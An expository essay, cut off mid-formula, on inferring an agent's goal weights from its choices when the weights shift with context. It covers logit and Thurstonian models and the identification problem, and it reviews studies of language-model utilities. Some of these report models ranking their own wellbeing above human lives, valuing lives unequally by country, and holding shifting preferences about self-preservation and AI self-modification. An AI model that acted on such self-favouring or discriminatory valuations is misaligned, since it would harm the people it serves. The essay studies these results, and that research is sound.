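# Inferring an agent's goal weights from its choices when the weights change with context

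## How the same choices can fit different goal weights

An agent with more than one goal has to trade them off. A traveller weighs the fare against the travel time, a patient weighs a drug's benefit against its side effects, and a software agent changing a program weighs the safety of the change against how soon it ships. With enough of these choices, an observer can try to infer how much each goal counts. Transport planners do this to estimate the monetary value of travel time, and health economists do it with questionnaires about hypothetical treatments. AI researchers infer what people want so that they can train a system on it, and they also study a trained system's choices to find out what it prioritizes.

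Inferring an agent's goal weights is a fairly ordinary estimation problem if the weights stay fixed across situations. It is harder when they change, because the observer has to infer both the weights and how they change from the same record of choices. Several answers can fit the whole record and still give different predictions for the next situation.

### The weighted-sum model

Much of the work on this problem starts from one simple model. Give every option a score on every goal, so that a release plan might score 5 on safety and 2 on speed. A *goal weight* is how much a unit of one goal's satisfaction counts in the agent's evaluation of an option. The agent multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. The weights may depend on the *context*, c, which means any feature of the situation that may change them: the task, the audience, the stakes, or the other options on offer.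 With scores x = (x₁, x₂, …) and weights w(c) = (w₁(c), w₂(c), …), the value of option x is

w(c)·x = w₁(c)x₁ + w₂(c)x₂ + …

The other options can count as part of the context, since people do seem to react to them. *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) gives a toy example in which a diner cares more about speed when the available restaurants are cheap and more about the wine list when they are expensive. In the paper's model, the weights are a base list plus an adjustment that depends on the set of options.

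Real choices are also noisy, so the model needs one more number. *Choice precision*, b, is how reliably the agent picks the option it values more. The probability that the agent picks x over y in context c is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b w(c)·(x − y)))

The agent's choice probabilities depend only on the difference in value between the two options. If that difference is zero, the agent is equally likely to choose either. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* works out the two extremes of precision. As precision falls to zero, the agent picks every option equally often, whatever it values, and as precision grows without limit, it always picks the better option.

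Suppose the precision b is 1, the weights w(c) are (1, 1), and x beats y by 2 units on the first goal but loses to it by 1 on the second. The value difference is 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent picks x with probability P = 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), are often easier to work with because they equal b w(c)·(x − y). A choice rate of 73% is a log-odds of about 1, and 88% is a log-odds of about 2.

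Economists call this the logit model. Machine learning researchers call the same formula Bradley-Terry-Luce or Boltzmann-rational, and they use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

### Precision, weights and exchange rates

In the formula, b and w appear only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving the precision b leaves every choice probability unchanged. An observer can therefore learn b·w₁ and b·w₂, but not b and the weights separately. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same problem in inferring players' payoffs from how they play, where a very rational player in a low-stakes game looks just like a very erratic player in a high-stakes game.

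Econometricians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the kind observed, given the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. They call two accounts *observationally equivalent* if both give the same probabilities to everything observed. Dufour and Hsiao (2007) point out in *Identification* that some function of the unknowns can be identified even when the unknowns themselves are not, which matters a great deal for goal weights. In their example, the data are draws from a bell curve whose mean is μ₁ − μ₂. Enough draws will determine the difference, but no number of draws will determine μ₁ or μ₂.

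Even when the same choices fit different goal weights, we can still infer the ratio of two weights. This ratio is the *exchange rate*, or how much of one goal the agent will give up for a unit of another. An agent with a safety-to-speed rate of 4 will give up as much as 4 units of speed for 1 unit of safety. Precision, b, multiplies both weights, so it cancels in the ratio: (b·w₁)/(b·w₂) = w₁/w₂. In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Design, Implement, and Analyze a Discrete Choice Experiment*, Pérez-Troncoso (2020) estimates how much patients would pay for a feature of a treatment by dividing the coefficient on the feature by the coefficient on price.

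Finding the exchange rate between two goals requires more than one kind of comparison. Write a comparison as the list of differences in scores, so that (2, −1) means up 2 on the first goal and down 1 on the second. Suppose the agent accepts (2, −1) 73% of the time and (1, −2) 27% of the time. The log-odds are about 1 and −1, which gives two equations, 2bw₁ − bw₂ = 1 and bw₁ − 2bw₂ = −1. The only solution is bw₁ = bw₂ = 1, an exchange rate of 1. The first comparison alone gives one equation for two unknowns, so infinitely many solutions fit. Virk and colleagues prove the corresponding result for two-player games. The observed play has to supply as many independent equations as there are weights, and it can't be uniformly random, because random play gives no information about what the agent wants. They also have to assume an overall size for the weights to separate them from precision. In simulations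 where the assumed size was wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the relative weights still came out nearly right.

So within a single context, being unable to identify the scale does little harm, because the observer can set b or one of the weights to 1. Bierlaire warns, however, that the scale still exists, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a specific context.

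This ambiguity matters more between contexts. Suppose the safety-to-speed rate goes from 1 to 2. Either safety now counts twice as much, giving weights (2, 1), or speed counts half as much, giving (1, 0.5). At precision 1, the agent accepts the option (2, −1) 95% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second, so an observer can tell which change happened if they know that precision stayed the same, but not otherwise. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, gives a similar example in which richer travellers may pay more to save an hour either because money counts less for them or because everything else counts more. The two explanations imply the same exchange rates but different choice probabilities, and Hess notes that this difference disappears if the noise in people's choices can also vary with income.

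An exchange rate can also change when the weights stay the same. In an example from Hess, a traveller responds to the logarithm of the fare. The coefficients are fixed, but the traveller will pay twice as much to save a minute on a trip that costs twice as much. An observer who scored fares in plain money would report that the traveller's weights depend on the trip. Because the model takes the scores as given, false beliefs can also be mistaken for different weights. An agent that wrongly believes an option is safe will look like one that doesn't care about safety.

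### Stakes and audience

Now suppose the context varies in two ways. The software agent's tasks have low or high stakes, and its audience is internal (colleagues) or public. The observer has seen many choices, but only from low-stakes internal work, where the safety-to-speed exchange rate is 1, and high-stakes public work, where it is 4.

The observer wants to find a *weight rule*, a function that assigns a set of goal weights to each context. At least three simple weight rules fit the observed choices.

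| Weight rule | Low, internal (observed) | High, public (observed) | High, internal | Low, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes multiply the rate by 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| A public audience multiplies it by 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Each doubles it | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the agent now gets a high-stakes task with an internal audience, and one option gains 1 unit of safety but loses 3 units of speed. If stakes drive the rate, the option's net value is 4 − 3 = 1. If audience drives it, the net value is 1 − 3 = −2, and if each doubles the rate, it is 2 − 3 = −1. With precision 1 and a speed weight of 1, the agent takes the option 73%, 12% or 27% of the time, respectively. Someone deciding whether to let this agent work unwatched on important internal systems would want to know which case holds, but they can't tell from the record.

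Other rules would fit the record as well as these three. On a log scale the multipliers become sums, and the record fixes only the sum of the stakes effect and the audience effect, which is log 4. For example, high stakes could multiply the rate by 8 while a public audience halves it. Dufour and Hsiao describe the same problem in linear regression, where if two explanatory variables always move together, the data determine some combination of their effects but not each effect separately. The usual solution is to add a restriction, such as "audience makes no difference". The separate estimates then depend on that restriction, so the observer needs a reason for it that doesn't come from the record.

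Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make the same criticism of models of how people move around cities in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. Inferred preferences can reproduce the routes drivers take today and still be no basis for predicting what drivers will do after a new toll or road closure.

One choice record from the high-stakes internal context would rule out at least two of the three rules. Suppose the rate there is 2. If stakes and audience each multiply the rate independently, the low-stakes public rate must also be 2. If a public audience matters only when the stakes are high, the low-stakes public rate is 1. With only these two features, the observer could observe that context too, leaving none to predict. But ten features with two values each make 1,024 contexts. No observer will see all of them, so any prediction about a new one requires an assumption about the form of the rule.

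### A change in precision or a change in weights

In the second example, we observe the agent in every context but see it make only a narrow set of comparisons. In the first context the agent has weights (1, 1) and precision 1, and it accepts the trade (2, −1) 73% of the time. In a second context it accepts the same trade 88% of the time.

The agent may be choosing more carefully. If its precision doubled, the log-odds rose from 1 to 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, which is a choice probability of 88%. Or the first goal may now count for more. If its weight rose to 1.5 and precision stayed at 1, the log-odds rose to 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, which also gives 88%.

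The two accounts predict opposite changes in how often the agent accepts the trade (1, −2). In the first context, it accepts 27% of the time. In the second, doubled precision gives log-odds of 2 × (1 − 2) = −2, which lowers acceptance to 12%, while the heavier first goal gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which raises it to 38%.

Intermediate and more extreme accounts also fit. For example, the second goal might no longer matter at all. Weights (1, 0) with precision 1 also give exactly 88% for the first trade, but they give 73% for the second, (1, −2). If the observer assumes only that neither weight is negative, the probability for the second trade could be anywhere from just above 0 to 73%.

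Many analysts unintentionally settle the matter by convention. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods for learning from human feedback treat precision as one fixed number that stands for the overall noise in people's answers. These methods therefore have to attribute a jump from 73% to 88% to a change in what people value, even if the raters were simply more awake in the second batch.

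Offering the agent the (1, −2) trade in the second context is enough to determine the exchange rate there, because the two log-odds give both products of precision and weight. If the agent accepts 12% of the time, the rate is still 1. It will remain unclear whether precision doubled or both weights did, but this makes no difference to choices within that context.

### Contexts that the observer can't see

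Both examples assume that the observer knows which context each choice came from. *Scaling choice models of relational social data* (Overgoor, Supaniratisai and Ugander, 2020) distinguishes this case from the one where the context is hidden. The observer can fit a separate set of weights to each context when the contexts are known, but has to fit a mixture when they are hidden. This involves assuming some number of sets of weights, then estimating the weights in each set together with the share of choices it applies to. A mixture is harder to fit because the procedure can get stuck on an answer that is better than similar answers but not the best overall.

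An observer who overlooks the hidden context can infer weights that the agent never has. For example, an agent might have weights (3, 1) in half of its choices and (1, 3) in the other half, with precision 1 throughout. It accepts the trade (1, −1) 88% of the time with the first weights and 12% with the second. The observer sees an overall acceptance rate of 50% and infers an exchange rate of 1, although the actual rate is always either 3 or 1/3.

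More varied comparisons would show that no single set of weights fits the agent's choices. Averaged over the two states, the agent accepts a free gain of 1 on the first goal 84% of the time and the trade (2, −1) 63% of the time. If both weights are equal, as the 50% figure implies, they would have to be about 1.7 to produce the 84% rate but about 0.5 to produce the 63% rate. The observer would still have to work out why a single set doesn't fit.

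Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens in RLHF when the model fitted to people's judgements doesn't account for hidden context. They define this as anything that affects the judgements but isn't an input to the model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. For example, one widely used dataset from Anthropic combines comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, and pooling them hides the goal behind each judgement. The paper proves that, with infinite data and pairs drawn uniformly, the standard method ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that raters prefer an option to the others. In its example, a college-advice chatbot learns to say less about a grant for poorer students because most of the users who gave feedback are well off and would rather read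 about something else. A bigger sample of the same users would give the same ranking.

### More data and different data

An inference about weights can fail because the observer has too few choices or the wrong kind. More choices fix the first problem. If the agent's true acceptance rate is 73%, 100 choices will measure it with a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, and 10,000 choices will reduce that to about 0.4. But a million more choices from low-stakes internal and high-stakes public work would only measure the rates of 1 and 4 more precisely. They would not show how much of the difference between those rates is due to stakes rather than to the work being public.

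*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) surveys the two dozen or so meanings that economists have given to "identification". Before considering estimation, Lewbel asks whether an observer who knew everything that unlimited data of a given type could show would know the quantity of interest. Lewbel insists that the answer always depends on a model, even in a pure experiment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies the same test in machine learning. The test is whether an infinite and exhaustive set of comparisons would be enough to infer a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one, leaving aside how good the learning algorithm is.

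If stakes and audience moved together in all but three of 10,000 choices, their separate effects would be identified in theory but hard to estimate in practice. Dufour and Hsiao call this kind of problem weak identification, and say that its practical consequences are essentially the same as those of having no identification.

There are roughly four competing views on what to conclude from this. The first is that an agent has a single set of weights that holds in every context. *Context-Dependent Heterogeneous Preferences* (2023), a comment on a model of insurance choices, calls this a key assumption of that model and works out what can be learned without it. The second is that the weights change according to a rule, which can be inferred from choices if the contexts vary enough. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) similarly needs enough variation across contexts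 for its results on insurance. The third, more pessimistic view is that choices always result from the weights combined with a *decision procedure* (the process that turns weights and beliefs into a choice, including its errors and shortcuts), so nobody can separate the two without assuming something about the procedure. The fourth is that we should stop trying to find the weights and instead find the range of predictions that the evidence allows. Economists call this approach partial identification, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) applies it to, among other things, people whose available options the observer can't see.

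## The view that one set of weights holds in every context

The simplest account of an agent with several goals is that its weights never change. If the software agent's safety-to-speed exchange rate is 2, it is 2 for both internal and public work, whatever the stakes. An observer who accepts this needs only one exchange rate for each pair of goals, rather than the 1,024 needed when ten two-valued features define the contexts and each context has its own rate. The observer can also measure the rate wherever choices are easiest to collect, such as in a questionnaire, and use it everywhere else.

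The account is easy to test, too. Suppose that the weights w are fixed but precision may vary, so that the log-odds of accepting a trade d in context c are b(c) w·d. Dividing the log-odds of one trade by those of another in the same context removes the precision:

(b(c) w·d₁) / (b(c) w·d₂) = (w·d₁) / (w·d₂)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on c, so the ratio must be the same in every context. In the earlier example, the agent's acceptance of (2, −1) rose from 73% to 88% in a second context, so its acceptance of (1, −2) must fall from 27% to 12% if the weights are fixed. A rate of 38% would rule out fixed weights, provided that the agent's beliefs about the options haven't changed. A change in precision can make the agent choose x over y more or less reliably, but an agent with fixed weights that usually picks x in one context won't usually pick y in another.

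### Fitting one utility scale to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large language models have coherent value systems, which developers could measure and edit. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Because 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they used an algorithm to choose the most informative pairs.

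They then fitted a *Thurstonian model* to the answers. In this model, the utility of an outcome o varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(o) and standard deviation σ(o). The agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, which gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If the two means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the agent picks x 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, it picks x 64% of the time. The σ terms do the job that choice precision does in the logit model, except that each outcome has its own. As before, the choices don't fix the scale. They don't fix the zero point either, because adding the same amount to every μ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

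This model gives each outcome a single number and doesn't break it down into scores on separate goals. To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of a good, such as the number of lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

One Japanese life then has utility b(Japan), because ln(1) = 0. The number of American lives with the same utility is exp((b(Japan) − b(US)) / a(US)). For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, this number was roughly 10. The same method ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If a differs between two goods, their exchange rate can vary with quantity even when the utility scale is fixed.

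The fit improved as models grew. Larger models had firmer preferences, and their utilities predicted more of the choices left out of the fit. The largest models had cycles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in less than 1% of the sampled triples. As models grew, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, as the theory of rational choice requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. It remains an open question whether such utilities motivate behaviour outside a questionnaire.

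All of this is evidence that the models' choices are coherent, which is a weaker claim than that their weights are fixed. The software agent, for example, has a safety-to-speed rate of 1 in low-stakes internal work and 4 in high-stakes public work. Within either context, its choices contain no cycles except those due to noise, and one utility scale fits them well. An observer who tested it in only one context would find this good fit but learn nothing about its rate in the other.

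The robustness checks are directly relevant because they varied the prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) lists the variations: translation into seven languages, different capitalisation, phrasing and option labels, and unrelated text placed before the question. The utilities remained stable under all of them. But these variations only change how the question looks, and the model's task is still to answer a questionnaire.

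### Consistency within one kind of decision

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ran stricter consistency tests on twelve models choosing between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The models had to answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word).

A language model picks tokens by the logit formula. It computes a score for every token, called a logit, and picks each token with a probability proportional to exp(logit/τ), where τ is a setting called *temperature*. Lowering the temperature raises choice precision. If a model's internals are public, an observer can calculate the log-odds directly from these scores instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

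The formula guarantees that some random-utility model describes the choices from any single menu, but not that the same utilities apply to the next menu. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested six properties that a stable preference should have, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Property | What a consistent model does | Range over twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the labels offered | 0.758 to 1.000 |
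| Reflexivity | Picks either label equally often when both portfolios are identical | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers more return with less risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Avoids cycles | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

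The low reflexivity scores come from position bias, mostly a tendency to pick the first option whatever it contains. Buchanan and Foster removed most of its effect from the other tests by presenting each menu in both orders.

Within this one task, a fixed exchange rate between return and risk fits well. In the fitted formula, a portfolio's value is μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is its expected return and σ its standard deviation, both in percent, and β is the rate at which the model trades return against risk. A single β per model explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in log-odds for the seven models with public internals. The rates differed enough between models to predict different choices. Between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 15% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30%, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (β = 0.003) should take the riskier portfolio and Mistral's Ministral 3 (β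 = 0.011) the safer one.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to fixed weights, because the other available options are part of the context. If both weights and precision are fixed, adding a third portfolio that is worse than the first two can't change the odds between them, but it did in every model. Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest score, 0.122, equivalent to a shift of about 2.7 in the log-odds. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.920, equivalent to about 0.16. These scores are hard to compare across models, though, because a percentage point of return moves Gemma's log-odds nearly 40 times as much as Llama's. In terms of expected return, the shifts are very roughly 1.8 percentage points for Gemma and 4 for Llama, so Llama may well have shifted more despite having the best score.

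The fixed-weights view is compatible with this result if the third option changes precision but not the weights. Buchanan and Foster found that the models' ordering of portfolios was fairly stable while the strength of their preferences was not. A change in precision would produce this pattern. A change in weights too small to reverse many choices would produce much the same one. Buchanan and Foster also note that people's risk preferences aren't consistent across domains, so a good fit in one portfolio task is limited evidence about other kinds of decisions.

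### Changing the task around the question

Trhlik and colleagues tested the view more directly by asking models the same questions in five settings, which they call *deployment contexts*. In four of them the model had a writing job, which was a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. The fifth was a neutral version with only the bare question. A line at the top of the prompt named the job, and an instruction to do it and then choose came after the options. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and together they made over 1.2 million choices.

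About half of these choices were between countries. Kerche, Zook and Graham had reported that GPT-4o-mini systematically favours the richer countries of the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 countries and six questions, four of them subjective (such as which country has "better vibes") and two more factual (which is more democratic, and which has the higher life expectancy). The choices differed between two contexts by more than chance in 37% of the 300 combinations of model, question and pair of contexts.

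They then ran two controls on Llama 3.3 70B. Context also made a significant difference for this model, in 37% of cases. Paraphrasing the two lines that set up the job made a significant difference in 10% of cases, and changing the temperature did in 5%. A test at the 5% level gives a positive result 5% of the time even when nothing has changed, so temperature had no detectable effect. The paraphrasing figure is 3 cases out of 30, and if the cases were independent, three or more would occur by chance about one time in five. The 37% for context is far above what chance would produce.

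It's less clear that all of the 37% concerns values. The share was 40% for the subjective questions and 31% for the two factual ones. The weight a model puts on longevity shouldn't affect its answer about which of two countries has the higher life expectancy. Yet when Trhlik and colleagues reran the study on Llama 3.3 70B without letting it reason first, its answers to that question differed significantly in nine of the ten pairs of contexts. Something besides the weights must have been changing, perhaps what the model recalled or how carefully it answered.

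The size of the shifts points more clearly to values. Between contexts, the gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries moved by 1.9 places on the subjective questions but only 0.4 on the factual ones. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned further towards the Global South when writing a vlog script and further towards the North in the neutral version. Sampling noise wouldn't move five models from four developers in the same direction.

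### Rankings and exchange rates across contexts

The rest of the choices followed Mazeika and colleagues' method more closely. Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions of the world, sums of money won or owed, animals saved, new powers for AI systems, and threats to the model itself. In each context, they asked about every pair 20 times and fitted a separate Thurstonian model.

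The rankings from any two contexts had a correlation of 0.96 on average, where 1 means identical. This is weaker support for fixed weights than it appears, because over 50 items a correlation of 0.96 is compatible with a typical move of about four places. The average move in the study was 2.5 places. After correction for the number of tests, an outcome's rank changed significantly in 21.9% of the comparisons between contexts, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

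The 60.8% figure includes every outcome that moved in at least one of the ten pairs of contexts, so it makes instability look more pervasive than it is in any one pair. Dividing the two figures shows that the outcomes that moved did so in an average of 3.6 pairs. A single unusual context could account for about that many, since each context appears in four pairs. Reddit was often the unusual context, and pairs that included it had shifts 39% larger than the rest.

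Even so, these changes in rank are a problem for fixed weights. Precision alone can't explain them, because it scales all the differences in utility without reordering the outcomes. Either the weights changed or something else in the model's evaluation did.

The exchange rates between outcomes also changed with context. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided one mean utility by the other in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. Each model's median result ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an average of 2.47 over the five models. On its face, this means an exchange rate measured as 1 in one context could easily be 2.5 in another.

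### How much of the spread could be noise

Among five noisy estimates of the same number, the largest is nearly always bigger than the smallest. If the estimates have independent bell-curve errors on a log scale with standard deviation s, the expected gap between them on that scale is about 2.33s. Errors of around 10% would therefore give a ratio of about 1.26 with no real shift, and errors of 20% would give about 1.59. For noise alone to produce a ratio of 2.47, the typical error would have to be a factor of about 1.5.

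Trhlik and colleagues report no noise baseline for the 2.47. They do account for sampling noise in the rank changes, by refitting the model to 1,000 resampled sets of choices, so the evidence that something shifted doesn't depend on this figure. The size of the shift is uncertain, however. Each outcome appears in 980 choices per context, which should keep the error well below a factor of 1.5 for most outcomes. But a ratio of utilities becomes very unstable when the denominator is close to zero, and some outcomes, such as receiving $1, probably have utilities near zero. This may be why the most extreme 5% of pairs had spreads of 38 or more on average.

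Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to 0 in every context, so a shift in the value of that one outcome relative to the others also changes every exchange rate in the table. Suppose that two outcomes have utilities of 3 and 1, a ratio of 3, and that in another context the value of "no change" is higher by 0.5 and everything else is the same. Measured from the new zero, the utilities are 2.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 5. A similar shift may have affected the exchange rates of Mistral Small 4, which rated the status quo much lower in the Reddit context.

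They also repeated the study on Qwen3-30B without letting it reason first, and the median spread fell from 2.33 to 1.36. Noise in that version can account for a spread of at most 1.36, which leaves the increase with reasoning to explain. In one appendix, they conclude that reasoning amplifies the effect of context. In another, on the country choices, they conclude that it amplifies noise more than the effect of context, since Llama 3.3 70B contradicted itself less often when it answered at once. Reasoning could do both in Qwen, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

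A baseline would be easy to produce by running the neutral context five times and calculating the same largest-to-smallest ratio. One could also split the existing choices from each context in half and compare the exchange rates from the two halves. Context would account for most of the 2.47 if the neutral runs gave a median of 1.3, but very little of it if they gave 2.2.

However, the ratios probably understate in one respect how much the trade-offs change. Trhlik and colleagues found a median spread of 1.89 for human life against money, and conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. This follows only if utility is proportional to money. In the curves that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, utility rises with the logarithm of money. If every tenfold increase in money adds 1 unit of utility, and $1 million has a utility of 6, then raising the utility of a life from 6 to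 7 increases the ratio of utilities by only 17%, but increases the monetary equivalent of the life from $1 million to $10 million.

### Changed preferences or changed guesses about the user

A defender of fixed weights can accept that the choices shifted and deny that the weights did. A language model writing a Reddit post presumably tries to write a good one, and which option it picks may affect how good the post is. We can add this to the formula as one more goal. Let s(x, c) be how well option x suits the piece of writing in context c, and let v be the weight on that goal:

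value of x in context c = w·x + v s(x, c)

Suppose that x beats y by 1 unit on the model's other goals, and that v is 1. In the neutral version, neither option suits the writing better, so at precision 1 the model picks x 73% of the time. If y would make the Reddit post livelier by 2 units, the net value of x over y is −1 and the model picks x 27% of the time. Its preference reverses even though w and v stay the same. If the observer doesn't know s, this account and one in which w changes can predict the same choice probabilities.

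This reading explains some of the results more naturally. In the Reddit context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked owing money unusually high and was relatively favorable toward a housing crash. It seems more likely that the model chose whatever would make a more provocative post than that writing for Reddit made it prefer being in debt. The vlog script raises a similar doubt. The model has to write it in the first person as the user who will deliver it, so the preference in the script may be the model's guess at the user's preference.

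Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they don't distinguish changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers about the user's expectations. They say that their conclusions hold whatever the cause. That's right for prediction, because someone who measured preferences in the neutral version would mispredict the Reddit choices either way, but it doesn't show that the weights themselves changed. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model's pairwise preferences shift substantially with who asks and how. That result is ambiguous in the same way, because the model can infer what people want to hear from who they are.

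This defence removes the fixed-weights view's great advantage, which was that an observer could measure the weights once and predict choices everywhere. If every new context comes with its own s, then even if the weights stay the same, the observer also has to find out what suits a legal brief or a medical note before predicting choices about it.

### The broad ordering

The best reply to Trhlik and colleagues is that the large differences in value persisted across contexts. Nuclear war and mass extinction stayed near the bottom of every model's ranking in every context, and the average correlation between contexts was still 0.98 when Qwen3-30B answered without reasoning. A defender can say that each model has one set of values, which its choices reveal only approximately, so the estimated values should be expected to vary slightly between contexts.

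An approximate rate is good enough for many decisions. Suppose the software agent's safety-to-speed rate is centred on 4 and varies by a factor of 2.47 between contexts, from about 2.5 to 6.3. In all these contexts, the agent should usually accept a loss of 1 unit of speed for a unit of safety, and usually refuse a loss of 10. The observer needs to know the context only for losses in between.

But the disputed claims about AI values tend to fall in between. Rankings of world events, with their extreme outcomes, were the most stable of the six domains. Rankings within human life, animal welfare and self-preservation changed more, and these domains include the subjects of Mazeika and colleagues' most alarming findings. GPT-4o's tenfold preference for Japanese over American lives might well hold in other contexts, since it's much larger than 2.47, but Trhlik and colleagues didn't test that model.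 They did find a ranking in Claude Sonnet 4.6 that changed with context. In the school essay, for six of the seven regions, the model ranked preventing an AI system from modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the vlog script, and for none in the news article, the Reddit post or the neutral version.

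## The view that weights follow a rule that choices can reveal

An agent whose exchange rates change with context may still be predictable. The software agent's safety-to-speed rate might always depend on the stakes in the same way, and an observer who learned this rule could predict the agent's trade-offs in unobserved contexts. Many choice theorists and econometricians think an observer can learn the rule if its form is known and the contexts in the data vary enough to determine the rest of it.

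A rule can greatly reduce the number of contexts the observer has to study. If each of the ten two-valued features in the earlier example multiplies the rate by its own factor, the only unknowns are a base rate and ten multipliers. The observer can find these 11 numbers from 11 well-chosen contexts and use them to calculate the rates in the other 1,013. If every pair of features can also have a joint effect, the number of unknowns rises to 56.

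### Contexts that change which properties matter

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe options by their properties, each of which an option either has or lacks. The context determines which of these properties matter to the agent, but the agent ranks bundles of properties the same way in every context. To explain the agent's choices, an observer has to find both the properties that matter in each context and the ranking of bundles.

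One of their examples is William, a dinner guest choosing a piece of fruit. He likes bigger fruit, but he cares more about being polite, which means not taking the last fruit of its kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple. If the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners, and he takes the banana. His goal weights might be 3 for politeness and 2 for getting a big fruit instead of a small one. The chocolate then multiplies the weight on politeness by 0 and leaves the weight on size unchanged.

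An observer can find out which properties matter in a context by adding or removing one property of one of two options and seeing whether the agent's choice changes. The evidence has to come from contexts of the same kind. Someone who picks moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day may still care about UV protection on a sunny one. The observer can also use choices to infer how the agent ranks bundles of properties. One bundle ranks at least as high as another if the agent ever chooses it when the other is available. Dietrich and List show that this method works if the observed menus are diverse enough and the agent cares only about properties that options have in every context, such as size.

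Without that last restriction, the explanation isn't unique. Dietrich and List prove that for any account in which the context changes which properties matter, there is another that implies the same choices but in which the same properties matter in every context. In the second account of William's choices, he always cares whether there is chocolate on the table. He favours polite options when there is none and ignores politeness when there is some. Since his choices can't show which account is true, Dietrich and List suggest looking at other evidence, such as what people say about their reasons, or preferring the account with fewer or more stable properties.

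They also work out when an observer can predict choices in a new context. Their three prediction methods differ in how many contexts they cover and how much the observer has to assume.

| Method | New contexts that it covers | What the observer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Those offering exactly the same bundles of properties as an observed context | Some explanation of this kind holds in every context |
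| Semi-courageous | Those sharing all the features of an observed context, if the options also look familiar once we ignore properties that don't matter | The explanation of the observed choices extends to the new ones |
| Courageous | As above, but sharing only the features that have affected what matters | The same, and no other feature ever affects what matters |

Suppose the software agent considers both safety and speed in low-stakes internal work, but only safety in high-stakes public work. Stakes and audience changed together, so under Dietrich and List's definition both count as features that affect what matters. High-stakes internal work matches neither observed context on both features, so even the courageous method makes no prediction about it.

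If the observer then sees the agent ignore speed in high-stakes internal work too, the courageous method stops treating audience as relevant. It treats low-stakes public work like low-stakes internal work, and so predicts that the agent will consider both goals there. That prediction could easily be wrong, because a public audience might be enough by itself to make the agent ignore speed, and all three observed contexts are consistent with that.

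### Rules in which the other options set the weights

A goal can also lose only part of its weight. In the noisy-choice model in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), every attribute keeps a positive attention weight. Other economists have proposed specific formulas for how the weights depend on the available options.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's theory of *salience* gives the most weight to the goal on which an option stands out. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) applies it to surveys about hypothetical candidates. Let x̄ₖ be the average score on goal k over the available options. A salience function σ(xₖ, x̄ₖ) measures how far an option's score is from that average, and the goals are then ranked, with rank rₖ = 1 for the most salient. The weight on goal k becomes

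wₖ δ^(rₖ − 1)

where δ is between 0 and 1. A standard choice for σ is |xₖ − x̄ₖ| / (xₖ + x̄ₖ), which makes a given gap less salient when the scores are high. A $5 difference in price stands out more between two sandwiches than between two laptops.

Kőszegi and Szeidl's theory of *focusing* uses the range of the options instead. The weight on goal k becomes

wₖ g(Δₖ)

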